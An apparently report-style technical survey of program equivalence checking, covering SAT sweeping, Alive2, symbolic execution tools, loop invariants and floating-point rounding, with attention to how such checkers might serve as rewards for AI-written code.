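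To compare two circuits, a tool joins them into a larger one called a miter, as *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains. Both circuits receive the same inputs, and each pair of matching outputs feeds a gate that outputs 1 if they differ. The circuits are equivalent exactly when no input makes any of these gates output 1. A SAT solver, which works on formulas made only of true-or-false variables, can search for an input that does.

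Modern tools split the miter problem into smaller proofs, a technique known as SAT sweeping. They first run random inputs through the miter and note which internal points in the two circuits always carry the same value. The solver then tries to prove each candidate pair equal, working from the inputs towards the outputs, as Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues describe. After each proof, the tool merges the two points, so the next comparison starts from a smaller circuit. Little may remain to prove by the time it reaches the outputs.

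Circuits suit this treatment partly because the number of input wires and the width of every value are fixed. Registers divide a chip into loop-free blocks of logic, which the tool can compare one at a time if both designs keep the same registers. These blocks contain no memory allocation or calls to unknown functions. Design tools also tend to preserve much of a circuit's structure when they optimise it, and Easy-Logic Technology's *Arithmetic Circuitry Verification in O(# of gates)* notes that checkers perform extremely well on designs with very similar structures.

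A solver that doesn't detect the similarity between two circuits can take a long time on even trivial problems. Biere and colleagues timed their solver, Kissat, on a miter of two identical circuits. It took 107 seconds with its techniques for finding matching parts switched off and 0.02 seconds with them on.

Arithmetic is difficult even for hardware tools. In one industrial circuit that Chen and colleagues examined, the solver's time rose steeply with the number of inputs a pair of internal points depended on. It took 1.75 seconds for a pair with 18 inputs, 29 seconds for one with 22, and 15 minutes for one with 26. A pair with 28 inputs was still unsolved after an hour.

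Another method, exact probability-based simulation, settled the 28-input pair in about three seconds. It assigns each input wire a probability of being 1 and calculates the output probability. The input probabilities are chosen so that two circuits with the same output probability must compute the same function. Its memory use doubles with each added input, and it failed on every pair with 36 or more inputs, all of which the SAT solver handled in under a hundredth of a second. Chen and colleagues' tool therefore chooses between the two methods for each pair. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, it proved 23 more than the widely used checker ABC.

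### Where the solver runs out of time

Alive2 does not divide its problems this way. According to Liao and colleagues, it times out mainly because it encodes the complete old and new functions together, and because the solver then expands every arithmetic operation into a circuit of true-or-false gates, a step known as bit-blasting.

The expansion is cheap for addition, which needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the width. Schoolbook multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, which means 64 combinations at 8 bits, 1,024 at 32 bits and 4,096 at 64 bits. Division is similarly expensive. The circuit also hides the algebra that would make a proof short. Liao and colleagues give the example of replacing the test

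(x / y) × y ≤ x

with "true", where x and y are unsigned. Dividing x by y gives a quotient q and a remainder r, with x = q × y + r, so q × y can never exceed x. Alive2 had not proved this for 32-bit integers after two hours.

Liao and colleagues also timed Alive2 on 30 correct rewrites from LLVM's public repository. Half were cases that Alive2 could prove within its usual limit of 10 seconds, and it proved each in less than a second. The other 15 were harder, with features such as multiplication, division and wide integers, and Alive2 proved only five of them within two hours. The researchers' own tool, which uses a language model to write proofs, proved the remaining ten. Because the researchers chose the second group for its difficulty, the results show how abruptly Alive2's performance drops, but not how often it fails in general.

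Incorrect rewrites were much easier for Alive2, which refuted 29 out of 30 with a median time of about a tenth of a second. Refuting a rewrite takes only one failing input, whereas a proof has to cover every input. If these results carry over to training, the solver would quickly find a counterexample for most wrong programs but would often reach no verdict on correct programs that multiply or divide. This could teach a model to avoid those operations.

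LLVM's guide advises contributors to shrink integers to 16, 8 or even 4 bits when a proof takes too long. But Alive2 checks one width at a time, and a proof at one width does not cover the others. For example, every 8-bit integer has at most eight 1s in binary, but the 32-bit integer 511 has nine. Without a compiler engineer to judge whether a rewrite depends on the width, an automated reward could use a narrow check as a quick filter for errors, with any counterexample run again at full width, but not as a replacement for the full proof.

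Alive2 also checks each function separately. According to its documentation, it does not support changes that span several functions and may report spurious counterexamples for them. Many refactorings move code between functions, and a function-by-function checker can refute such a change even when the whole program behaves exactly as before.

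## Checking a change inside a larger program by symbolic execution

Symbolic execution can follow a call from one function into another, so it can compare two versions of a program even when a refactoring has moved code between functions. The checker runs each version on symbols such as w instead of actual values. For each path through the code, it records what the program returns and which inputs lead to that result. Large programs have too many paths to follow, and most of the research concerns which ones a checker can safely skip.

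### Comparing two versions path by path

Suppose a shop charges 5 euros to deliver a parcel of up to 10 kilograms, plus 2 euros for each additional kilogram. The old function tests whether the weight w, in whole kilograms, is at most 10. A model rewrites the function with a slightly different test and a shorter formula.

The checker doesn't know w, so it can't tell which branch to take and follows both. For each path it records the result and a path condition, which an input must satisfy to take that path:

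| Version | Path condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | w ≤ 10 | 5 |
| Old | w > 10 | 5 + 2 × (w − 10) |
| New | w < 10 | 5 |
| New | w ≥ 10 | 2w − 15 |

The solver then takes each old path with each new one and looks for a weight that satisfies both conditions but gives different results. For heavy parcels the query is

w > 10 and w ≥ 10 and 5 + 2 × (w − 10) ≠ 2w − 15.

The two results are the same expression, so the solver returns "unsat". It does the same for light parcels, where both versions return 5. No weight satisfies both w > 10 and w < 10. The remaining pair, w ≤ 10 and w ≥ 10, overlaps only at w = 10, where both versions return 5. The functions are therefore equivalent. If the model had written the new test as w < 9, the solver would have found the only wrong charge, at w = 9, where the new code returns 3 instead of 5.

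### A million paths in each version

Each additional if-statement that does not depend on the others doubles the number of paths. A function with 20 of them has 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths, and two versions of it have 2^40 pairs of paths, or about 1.1 × 10^12. At a thousandth of a second per query, checking every pair would take about 35 years. Researchers call this path explosion. Loops add a path for every possible number of iterations, so many tools stop after a fixed number of iterations.

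Most pairs of old and new paths have no inputs in common. If both versions test the same 20 conditions, each old path overlaps with only one new path. *PASDA* (Glock, Pichler and Pinzger, 2023) takes advantage of this with a tool for Java that runs the old and new code one after the other as a single program. The tool carries the old path's condition into the new code and abandons any branch that contradicts it. In this example, about a million pairs still remain.

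*ARDiff* (Badihi, Akinotcho and colleagues, 2020) follows each version's paths separately and joins the results into one formula per version. It then needs only one query to check whether the two formulas can ever give different results. This avoids running the new code again for every old path, but the solver must handle all the cases at once. Not looking inside the unchanged code saves more work.

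### Leaving unchanged code out of the formula

Suppose both versions call an unchanged function, price, which works out the price of a product p in several thousand lines of code. The old version returns 2 × price(p) and the new one returns price(p) + price(p). The checker can treat price as an uninterpreted function, as SymDiff did with the helper that tested for even numbers. The solver then knows only that

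if p = q, then price(p) = price(q).

If v is the unknown price, the solver searches for a value of v where 2v ≠ v + v and finds none. The proof holds for any function `price`, including the real one, regardless of its length.

The assumption has to be true, however. If price also counted its calls, the count would be two in the new version and one in the old. The checker would miss this difference unless it treated the counter as another argument and another result. Badihi and colleagues assume that methods have no such side effects.

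Regression verification, which Godlin and Strichman developed to compare successive versions of a program, applies this idea to one pair of functions at a time, starting with functions that call no others and working up to their callers. Suppose the function invoice calls tax, which calls round, and an agent has changed only tax. The checker compares the two versions of tax, treating round as an uninterpreted function. If it proves them equivalent, it doesn't need to check invoice separately, because invoice's code is unchanged and everything it calls behaves as before. A change to one function in a very large program may therefore need only one proof.

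When a function calls itself, the checker cannot prove the callee equivalent first, so it assumes that the recursive calls in both versions return equal results and proves that the rest of the code then agrees. This proof by induction establishes only partial equivalence. Godlin and Strichman report that the assumption, which comes automatically from having two similar versions, is enough in most practical cases.

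*SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) checks programs in Boogie, an intermediate language for verification. Other programs translate C, C# and x86 machine code into Boogie, so the checker doesn't depend on the original programming language.

Differential symbolic execution (DSE), which Suzette Person and colleagues introduced in 2008, also hides unchanged blocks inside a changed function. It represents the value of each variable a block sets as an uninterpreted function of the variables the block reads. If 19 of the 20 if-statements in the earlier example were inside such blocks, each version would have two paths left, and the checker would have four pairs of paths to compare.

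### When hidden code causes a false alarm

Replacing a function with an uninterpreted one cannot make the checker prove two programs equivalent when they behave differently, as long as the checker includes all of the function's inputs and effects. It can, however, cause false alarms like SymDiff's, because the solver may give the function a value that the real code never produces.

Badihi and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical method. The old version divides by 200 + bess and the new one by acc + bess. An unchanged line near the top sets acc to 200, so the versions agree, but DSE hides that line from the solver. The solver can then set acc to 7 and report a false difference.

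Their tool, ARDiff, starts from the same abstraction and restores hidden statements one at a time until it reaches a verdict or runs out of time. It gives priority to statements whose values the two versions use a different number of times, and among those it picks ones outside loops and with little multiplication. In this example, it first restores the line that sets acc. The versions also return different expressions when the input arg is 0, twoarg × bess in the old one and twoarg in the new one. ARDiff next restores the line twoarg = 2 × arg, which shows that both results are 0. This completes the proof with a loop and its power calculations still hidden. If ARDiff had instead restored the line that computes bess, which contains a power, the solver would have failed to reach an answer.

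A function can also differ from its old version only on inputs that the program never passes to it. If the new tax function mishandles negative amounts but invoice never passes one, the check on tax fails even though the program behaves as before. The checker can then follow the call from invoice into tax and compare the two versions of invoice instead. *PEQcheck* (Jakobs, 2021) works at a smaller scale, checking each refactored segment of code separately while taking the surrounding code into account.

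Because of these false alarms, a failed abstract check may not mean that the programs differ. Badihi and colleagues left SymDiff and RVT (Godlin and Strichman's tool) out of their comparison because both can prove equivalence but not disprove it.

### Results on small Java methods

Badihi and colleagues tested ARDiff on Java methods of 4 to 148 lines, most of them numerical routines. For most of the methods, they created one version with one to three random edits that preserved behaviour and another with one to three that changed it. With a five-minute limit, ARDiff proved 63 of 73 equivalent pairs (86%) and refuted 38 of 69 different ones (55%). Their reimplementation of DSE proved 35 and refuted 27. When ARDiff chose at random which statements to restore, it proved only 50 pairs, so much of its advantage comes from the order in which it restores them.

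Glock and colleagues later ran four tools on 141 of these pairs. By their count, the programs ranged from 8 to 201 lines and averaged 52.5. The fourth tool, PRV, compares paths without hiding any code. It was not available, so they used a simplified version of PASDA instead.

| Tool | Equivalent pairs proved, of 73: 10 seconds | One hour | Different pairs refuted, of 68: 10 seconds | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
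| PASDA | 38 | 51 | 48 | 53 |
| ARDiff | 45 | 49 | 33 | 37 |
| DSE | 30 | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| PRV (stand-in) | 34 | 42 | 48 | 53 |

PASDA decided 61% of the pairs in 10 seconds and 74% in an hour, so allowing 360 times as much time produced only 18 more verdicts. No tool gave a wrong verdict. ARDiff proved only 48 pairs equivalent at the five-minute limit, compared with 63 in its own paper. Glock and colleagues had fixed two bugs in ARDiff and ran it with their own search limit and hardware, which suggests that scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the set-up.

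The better tool depends on whether the new code is right. PASDA checks each pair of paths as soon as it finishes them and stops at the first real difference, so it is better at refuting wrong code. ARDiff hides difficult code from the start and proves more program pairs equivalent when time is short. With five minutes each, the two tools together decided 104 program pairs, as many as PASDA alone decided in an hour.

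For pairs it can't decide, PASDA guesses from the paths it has analysed. At the 10-second limit it labelled 38 undecided pairs "maybe equivalent", but 10 of them were not equivalent. A reward that treated this label as a pass would accept many wrong programs.

Even a proof of equivalence may not account for rounding. Glock and colleagues present two functions as equivalent that return x + y + 1 and 1 + x + y, where x is an integer and y a 64-bit floating-point number. In Java, when x = 1 and y = 2^53, the first returns 2^53 and the second returns 2^53 + 2. The benchmark is also limited to integers and floating-point numbers. Badihi and colleagues had removed 14 methods that used strings or arrays, which their symbolic execution engine did not fully support.

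### UC-KLEE on C libraries and real patches

Ramos and Engler's *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code* describes UC-KLEE, a tool that compares two C functions, including ones that use pointers and data structures. It is designed to need only the two functions from the user. When a function receives a pointer, UC-KLEE waits until the code first reads through it, then creates an object there with unknown contents. It runs one function, restores the memory, runs the other on the same inputs, and compares the return values and all the memory a caller could reach. If both functions crash with the same type of error, it counts them as agreeing.

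Ramos and Engler gave UC-KLEE up to 10 minutes per function. They compared 143 functions from two independently written versions of the C standard library, Newlib and uClibc, and then 203 functions that had changed between two releases of uClibc:

| Comparison | Functions | Verified | Different | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newlib and uClibc | 143 | 66 | 57 | 20 |
| Two releases of uClibc | 203 | 84 | 20 | 99 |

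"Verified" means UC-KLEE explored every path for inputs up to a fixed size, typically 8 bytes for an array or string, so a bug that appears only with longer strings could remain. In the second comparison, tool limitations such as unsupported inline assembly, rather than the time limit, stopped UC-KLEE on about 70% of the undecided functions.

UC-KLEE could prove two functions equivalent even when they worked differently. Newlib and uClibc each have a function that finds the lowest 1 in a binary number. Newlib's version tests the digits one by one, while uClibc's repeatedly halves the part of the number it has to search. UC-KLEE proved the two equivalent in 6.8 seconds after following 33 paths.

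At least seven of the 57 differences between the libraries were real bugs. Others came from choices that the C standard leaves open. For example, a function that tests whether a character is a digit may return any non-zero number for "yes". Ramos and Engler wrote a five-line filter that converts every non-zero result to 1, which removed the false alarms for this function and 11 similar ones.

UC-KLEE was also tested on 622 functions, each compared with an identical copy of itself. It reported 12 as different, which exposed faults in the tool, and verified only 335. Anyone who plans to use a checker as a reward can easily run the same test to measure how often it wrongly reports a difference and how much of the code it can handle.

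In *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution*, Ramos and Engler (2015) checked more than 800 real patches to BIND and OpenSSL, two widely used internet programs. They looked only for new crashes, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether any other change in behaviour is a mistake. Their tool, UC-KLEE, skipped every path that had not run changed code and could no longer reach it. It found 12 bugs, including two that attackers could use to disable OpenSSL, and verified that 115 patches, about one in seven, introduced no new crashes on inputs up to a limited size. They left out patches that changed a function's parameters or a data structure's fields, which UC-KLEE could not handle.

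Starting in the middle of a program also causes false alarms, because UC-KLEE has no information about what the callers guarantee. If a function requires a valid pointer, the tool will still test it with an invalid one. Comparing two versions removes many of these alarms, since the old code usually crashes on the same input.

### Changes written by AI

Recent studies of AI-written code tend to use checks other than symbolic execution. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, explain that symbolic execution needs code that can run, accurate models of libraries and side effects, and path conditions that a solver can handle. Incomplete repositories and translations between languages often fail to meet these requirements. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) used random testing instead and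 found changed behaviour in 19% to 35% of refactorings, depending on the model.

The method closest to symbolic execution in this work is bounded model checking, which encodes all of a program's behaviour up to a fixed loop limit as one formula. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026), whose own method has agents write proofs, mentions two examples. VERT uses bounded model checking to check translations by language models. T-LLM combines the bounded model checker CBMC with a language model as a judge, and has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%. When the judge alone can approve a program, the combined verdict is only as reliable as the judge, so a training reward should keep the judge's approvals separate from proofs.

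As with the compiler tests, results on human patches and artificial edits may overstate how well these tools would work on an agent's edits. The edits in Badihi and colleagues' benchmark changed about 12% of a method's statements on average, which left plenty of unchanged code to hide. When a rewrite changes every line, as in two small examples by Glock and colleagues, PASDA cannot hide anything and has to analyse both versions in full. A reward given only for proofs would therefore favour small edits, even where the code needed larger restructuring.

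## Checking loops

Alive2 and most symbolic execution tools follow a loop for only a fixed number of iterations. To cover every iteration, a checker needs an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after each iteration. Tools can unroll a loop to a bound automatically, but someone or something has to find the invariant.

### Unrolling to a bound

To unroll a loop 64 times, the checker replaces it with 64 copies of its body, each of which runs only if the loop condition still holds. This produces loop-free code that a solver can compare with the new version. The checker ignores inputs that need more than 64 iterations, so its proof doesn't cover them.

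Suppose a function uses a loop to add up the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, in 32-bit unsigned arithmetic that wraps around at 2^32. A model replaces the loop with the formula n × (n − 1) / 2. This is correct in ordinary algebra, but the new code multiplies before it halves, and the product can overflow:

| n | n × (n − 1) | Loop returns | New code returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,032 | 2,016 | 2,016 |
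| 65,536 | 4,294,901,760 | 2,147,450,880 | 2,147,450,880 |
| 65,537 | 4,295,032,832, which wraps to 65,536 | 2,147,516,416 | 32,768 |

The two versions agree for every n up to 65,536, so a check bounded at 64 iterations accepts the change. Unrolling exposes the error only if the bound is at least 65,537, and the formula then contains that many copies of the loop body. Liao and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because a low bound misses bugs in later iterations and a high one makes the query too hard to solve.

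Ordinary testing could easily catch this bug, because the results differ for half of all 32-bit values of n. Ten runs on random values would almost certainly include a failure. A few runs on large inputs are therefore a useful addition to any bounded check, and they take little compute.

### Covering every iteration with an invariant

King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, give three conditions that an invariant must meet:

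- Initiation: it holds when the loop starts.
- Preservation: if it holds and the loop runs once more, it still holds.
- Exit: if it holds and the loop stops, the required result follows.

Each condition involves at most one pass through the loop body, so the solver doesn't have to unroll the loop. Together, the conditions cover any number of iterations by induction.

In the summation loop, let i be the next number to add and s the total so far. An obvious guess at the invariant is that s always equals i × (i − 1) / 2, calculated as in the new code. This holds at the start, when i and s are both 0, but the loop does not preserve it. When i is 65,536, s is 2,147,450,880. Adding i gives 2,147,516,416, but the formula gives 32,768 for the next value of i. The solver can find this failure without working through the 65,536 iterations before it. Running both versions with n = 65,537 then confirms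 that the bug is real. This step is necessary because a failed invariant may only mean that the guess was wrong.

The repair is to halve whichever factor is even before multiplying:

T(n) = (n / 2) × (n − 1) if n is even,

T(n) = n × ((n − 1) / 2) if n is odd.

The product can still wrap, but now it wraps to the same value as the loop's total. The invariant that proves this is

i ≤ n and s = T(i).

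It holds at the start because T(0) = 0. For preservation, the solver has to show that T(i + 1) = T(i) + i. If i is even, write it as 2k:

T(i + 1) = (2k + 1) × k = k × (2k − 1) + 2k = T(i) + i.

If i is odd, write it as 2k + 1:

T(i + 1) = (k + 1) × (2k + 1) = (2k + 1) × k + (2k + 1) = T(i) + i.

Both identities remain true when the arithmetic wraps. The loop stops when i = n, so it returns T(n), just like the new code.

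The invariant must also be strong enough to prove the result. The statement i ≤ n satisfies initiation and preservation by itself, but it is too weak because it does not constrain s. Even with the right invariant, the preservation query contains a 32-bit multiplication, which may be slow to solve. A proof assistant such as Lean can instead use the algebra directly, and it needs no bound on the loop.

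Some tools use k-induction, which sometimes needs no separate invariant. The checker tests the first k iterations, then tries to prove that any k correct iterations in a row are followed by another correct one. *Partial Contracts Suffice* does this with the model checker ESBMC. If the induction succeeds, the proof covers every iteration. Otherwise ESBMC keeps unrolling until the loop ends or time runs out.

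The researchers ran this check on 272 pairs of C programs from EqBench, a benchmark that includes loops, floating-point arithmetic and arrays. With five minutes per query, it gave a result for 70 pairs and never classed two different programs as equivalent. It reported a difference in 14 pairs that EqBench labels equivalent, though the researchers found that EqBench had mislabelled nine pairs.

Language models then wrote partial descriptions of what the old function does. ESBMC checked each description and used it in place of the old code. This raised the number of verdicts to between 102 and 106, depending on the model, but only 7 to 11 of the additional verdicts were correct. Nearly all the others were false alarms, which would penalise correct code if a training reward treated them as refutations.

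### Running two loops in step

If both versions contain a loop, the checker can often prove them equivalent without describing what either loop computes. It builds a product program, which runs the two loops side by side on separate copies of their variables, and looks for a relation between their states. If the old loop keeps a total in s and the new one keeps it in t, the relation may be s = t, even if the calculation that updates them is complicated.

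The solver checks that the relation holds at the start, that one step of each loop preserves it, that the loops stop together, and that the final outputs are equal. The tool LLREVE finds such relations automatically by passing the problem to a solver that can search for unknown predicates.

The difficulty of the proof depends on which iterations the product program pairs up, a choice called alignment. *Relational Verification using Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wei et al., 2019) illustrates this with two functions that find the largest element of an array. One starts with the first element as its maximum and loops from index 1, while the other loops from index 0 and treats that index as a special case.

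If the product program starts both loops together, the second is always one element behind, so the two maxima can differ along the way. The invariant then has to say that each maximum is the largest of all the elements read so far. Automated tools struggle with statements like this about every element of an array. If the product program instead runs the first iteration of the second loop separately, both loops continue from index 1 and the invariant is much simpler:

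i₀ = i₁ and max₀ = max₁.

The number of possible proof strategies grows exponentially with the size of the programs. Chen and colleagues collected 37 proof rules, including one for running two loops together and one for separating off an iteration. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy to choose which rule to try next, rewarding it for choices that led to a proof. Their tool, Coeus, solved 88% of 259 problems about pairs of programs, while the existing tools they tried solved fewer than half.

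Some of the pairs were programs written by different people, such as separate solutions to the same programming challenge. These may resemble an AI model's rewrite more closely than a compiler's small edits do. Coeus also shows that a formal checker can safely include a learned component. A poor policy wastes time, but it cannot cause a false proof because a solver still checks every condition.

### Loops that do not line up

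Two loops can run in step only if they take the same number of iterations, as Hamza and Fedyukovich point out in *Automated Alignment for Equivalence Checking*. Vectorisation usually changes that number, because a vector instruction processes several array elements at once, so one iteration of the new loop may replace eight of the old. The checker can pair eight old iterations with one new one, but if the array's length is not a multiple of eight, the new code usually needs a second loop for the remaining elements, and the checker has to align that loop too.

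Reordered loops are harder still to check. Suppose the old code fills a 1,000-by-1,000 table row by row, and the new code fills it column by column. After 1,000 steps, the old code has filled the first row and the new code has filled the first column, so only one cell is filled in both tables. The tables match again only at the end, so any invariant must describe exactly which cells each version has filled.

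Tiled code, which works through the table in small blocks to make better use of the processor's cache, falls in between. With blocks of 10 by 10, both versions have filled the same ten rows after every 10,000 steps, so the checker can compare them at those points. It still needs a complicated invariant for the steps between those points.

Running the programs can help find both the alignment and the invariant. In *Data-Driven Equivalence Checking* (2013), Rahul Sharma, Eric Schkufza, Berkeley Churchill and Alex Aiken recorded the values of variables while two loops ran on test inputs, then used these to guess how the variables were related. For example, an old loop might calculate 5 × i in each iteration, while the new one adds 5 to a variable y. If i takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 while y takes 0, 5, 10 and 15, linear algebra gives the guess y = 5i. A solver then checks whether the relation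 always holds. If every test used n = 4, the guess might also include n = 4, but the solver would reject it. Too little test data can therefore make the proof fail, but the solver's check prevents it from leading to a false proof.

Churchill, Padon and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, also use recorded runs to choose the alignment. They look for a way to match up the two programs' execution traces, then use that match to build a product program. With this method they proved that vectorised versions of 56 loops from the Test Suite for Vectorizing Compilers (TSVC), a standard set of short loops, were correct.

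It also verified a hand-optimised version of strlen, the C function that measures a string by looking for the zero byte at its end. Dutta (2022) reproduces the code in slides on the paper. The simple version reads one byte at a time. The optimised version does the same until it reaches a memory address divisible by eight, then reads eight bytes at once and uses a short bit calculation to test whether any of them is zero. The correct alignment therefore matches one iteration of the simple loop to each iteration of the optimised loop at first, then eight to each. The point where the ratio changes depends on the string's position in memory.

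These proofs took a lot of computing power. According to *pldi19 equivalence checker*, the page for the published software, the full system split the work across many cloud machines. The public version runs on one core and can reliably check only some of the TSVC loops. Using the method as a training reward would mean checking thousands of programs, which would take a lot of computing power unless most of them had much simpler loops.

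### Invariants proposed by language models

A language model can also guess invariants, because a solver will reject wrong guesses. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), a reasoning model proposes invariants and the solver Z3 checks them. If Z3 finds a counterexample, the model uses it to repair the proposal. *Quokka* (2025) checks both that an invariant is valid and that it helps prove the required result, because a validity check alone would accept any statement that is always true.

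Splitting the problem this way can speed up verification, but either part can still be too hard. Wei (2026), in *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization*, lists the ways verification can fail: the solver may refute the invariant, or it may time out on the invariant, the final result, or both.

King and Koutavas fine-tuned models small enough to run on consumer hardware. They took correct invariants from 1,600 verified Dafny programs and damaged them with small edits. One edit changed "the index is at most the list's length" to "the index is less than the list's length", which is false after the last iteration, when the two are equal. They trained the models to restore the original invariant from the damaged one and Dafny's error message. In other training examples, the invariant was missing.

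They then tested the models on 472 programs that Dafny could not verify without loop invariants:

| Model | Before training, one attempt | After training, one attempt | After training, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.1% | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.3% | 53.6% | 54.4% |

The attempts are made separately for each method in a program. The trained models gained little from four more attempts when given error messages, so retrying may not help prove many of the remaining programs.

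All these studies prove that a program meets a specification or assertion, not that two programs are equivalent. Equivalence may be easier to prove when the two programs' loops are similar, because the invariant can consist of simple equalities such as s = t, but it may be harder when the model also has to work out how to align the loops, which a proof about a single loop does not require.

### Vectorised loops written by GPT-4

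Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, combined AI-written loops with equivalence checking. They had GPT-4 vectorise 149 loops from TSVC and compared each result with the original on random arrays. A single attempt per loop produced code that passed for 72 loops. With 100 attempts, at least one version passed for 125. They then checked those 125 with Alive2, using two further techniques on the loops it could not decide:

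| Check | Loops checked | Verified | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 with its own unrolling | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2 after unrolling the C code | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Alive2 on one array element at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

In total, Alive2 verified 57 of the 149 loops, or 38%. It refuted 37 of the 125 that had passed the tests, or about 30%. Generating many attempts and keeping one that passes may have contributed to these refutations, since each attempt is another chance for wrong code to pass a weak test.

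In one refuted example, the original loop reads an element of array c only when the matching element of array b is zero or negative. GPT-4's version reads eight elements of c every time, including ones the original would skip. This can cause undefined behaviour, which the random tests did not reveal.

Unrolling the C code before checking it more than doubled the number of proofs. Taneja and colleagues had assumed that the number of iterations was a multiple of the vector width, usually eight. Under that assumption, the original loop could never stop partway through a group of eight, so they copied its body eight times and left out the exit tests in between. This small change gave the solver a much simpler problem.

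The proofs depend on that assumption, so they do not cover array lengths that leave a remainder. They cover only one iteration of the vectorised loop, or eight of the original, and would miss an error that first appeared in the second group of eight. They also assume that the arrays do not overlap in memory. If a loop sets a[i] to b[i] + 1 and b starts one element before a, then b[i] is the same memory as a[i − 1], and each iteration depends on the one before. Processing eight elements at once would give a different result. Anyone who accepts such a rewrite has to make sure that every caller satisfies these conditions.

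Later work uses the checker while generating the code. In *VecTrans* (2025), the model rewrites a loop so that an ordinary compiler can vectorise it, and uses failed tests and Alive2's results to correct its mistakes. The model no longer has to write vector instructions, so its version can stay closer to the original, which should make the two easier to align. *VecTrans* also tests more carefully, deliberately breaking the function to confirm that the tests then fail.

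*LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues) uses Alive2's verdicts to train a model, but only to simplify short instruction sequences, and it excludes training examples on which Alive2 times out. For loops, the main advance since 2024 is in proofs that cover any number of iterations. Models can now supply many of the invariants these proofs need, which used to require an expert.

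## Checking floating-point arithmetic, memory, and input and output

Most of the examples so far have used whole numbers and functions that only return a value. Real programs also calculate with fractions, share memory, write files and run several threads. Some of these features only slow the solver down, while others require an accurate description of something outside the code, such as a database. The definition of "the same behaviour" can also be stricter or looser than users want, which a faster solver would not fix.

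### Why exact equality rejects ordinary optimisations

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, so near 10^16 it can represent only every second whole number. The sum 10^16 + 1 falls between two of these and rounds back to 10^16. As a result,

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1.

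Reordering a floating-point sum can change its result. Fast code often reorders sums, because splitting a long sum among several threads changes the order in which the numbers are added.

Even removing "+ 0.0" from an expression can change a program's result. Floating point has two zeros, and −0.0 + 0.0 gives +0.0, so x + 0.0 is not the same as x when x is −0.0. A program can tell the two zeros apart because dividing 1 by +0.0 gives +∞, while dividing 1 by −0.0 gives −∞.

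Popov (2024), in *[llvm] InstSimplify*, reported that Alive2 rejected a proposed change to LLVM over an even smaller difference. The change replaced "if x is 1, return y; otherwise return y × x" with y × x alone. In the counterexample, x is 1 and y is NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0 / 0). Both versions return NaN, but with different sign bits.

All these rejections are correct if equivalence means identical bits. The limit is in the definition, which is stricter than most numerical code needs.

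Some rewrites are meant to preserve every bit of the result, and the obstacle for these is the computation needed to check them. To encode one floating-point addition, the solver has to use true-or-false variables to represent aligning the two numbers, adding them, shifting the result back into standard form and rounding it. Multiplying two double-precision numbers requires combining 53 × 53 = 2,809 pairs of bits before any rounding.

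In *Alive-FP*, Menendez, Nagarakatte and Gupta encoded 104 short LLVM rewrites this way and found seven wrong ones. One replaced 0.0 − (−0.0 − x) with x, which gives −0.0 instead of 0.0 when x is −0.0. Another was wrong under only one of two readings of LLVM's manual. Although each rewrite had only a few instructions, Z3 could not finish checking three of them in any number format, and it failed on others in the wider formats. Z3's support for floating point was less than a year old at the time, according to *LifeJacket* (2016), which describes a similar tool, so these checks may be easier today.

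LLVM also lets developers relax the rules for individual operations. They can declare that NaN and infinity never occur, or that the sign of zero doesn't matter, and Alive-FP accounts for these declarations. Alive-FP still rejects rewrites that rely on the "fast" setting, which permits reordering. *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (2025) describes an attempt to prove such optimisations correct in a proof assistant.

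### Allowing for rounding

A looser definition has to state how much difference is acceptable. One option is to prove an error bound ε:

for every x in D, |P(x) − Q(x)| ≤ ε.

For a sum of n numbers, the usual estimate of the largest possible rounding error is about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2^−53 in double precision. For 10^16, 1 and −10^16, this comes to about 4.4, although the true sum is 1. The bound is correct but far too loose to separate a good rewrite from a bad one. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, decided against error bounds for this reason, since contrived inputs can make the worst case enormous.

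Restricting the inputs lowers the estimate. For a function that adds 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, it falls to about 10^−10 in double precision, but is still about 0.06 in the 32-bit format common in AI code.

Tests usually take the simpler approach of running both versions on sample inputs and accepting any difference below a fixed tolerance, such as 0.01. But these differences can add up if each version is checked only against the previous one. Suppose three successive versions of a function return 1.000, 1.008 and 1.016. Each is within 0.01 of the one before, but the third differs from the first by 0.016. After ten rewrites checked this way, the result can drift by up to 0.1. The checker should compare every version with the original.

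A tolerance also undermines regression verification, which relies on equal arguments giving equal results. But nearly equal arguments can give very different results. If a caller approves a loan for any score of at least 0.5, scores of 0.499 and 0.501 lead to opposite decisions.

Tolerances can hide real bugs too. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes one in FlagGems, a library of GPU code. A routine stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance of some data and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover v later, the code should have subtracted ε from 1/r², but it added ε instead, which makes the result too large by 2ε. If ε is 0.00001, the error is only 0.00002. A tolerance loose enough to accept correct sums computed in a different order can easily accept this error.

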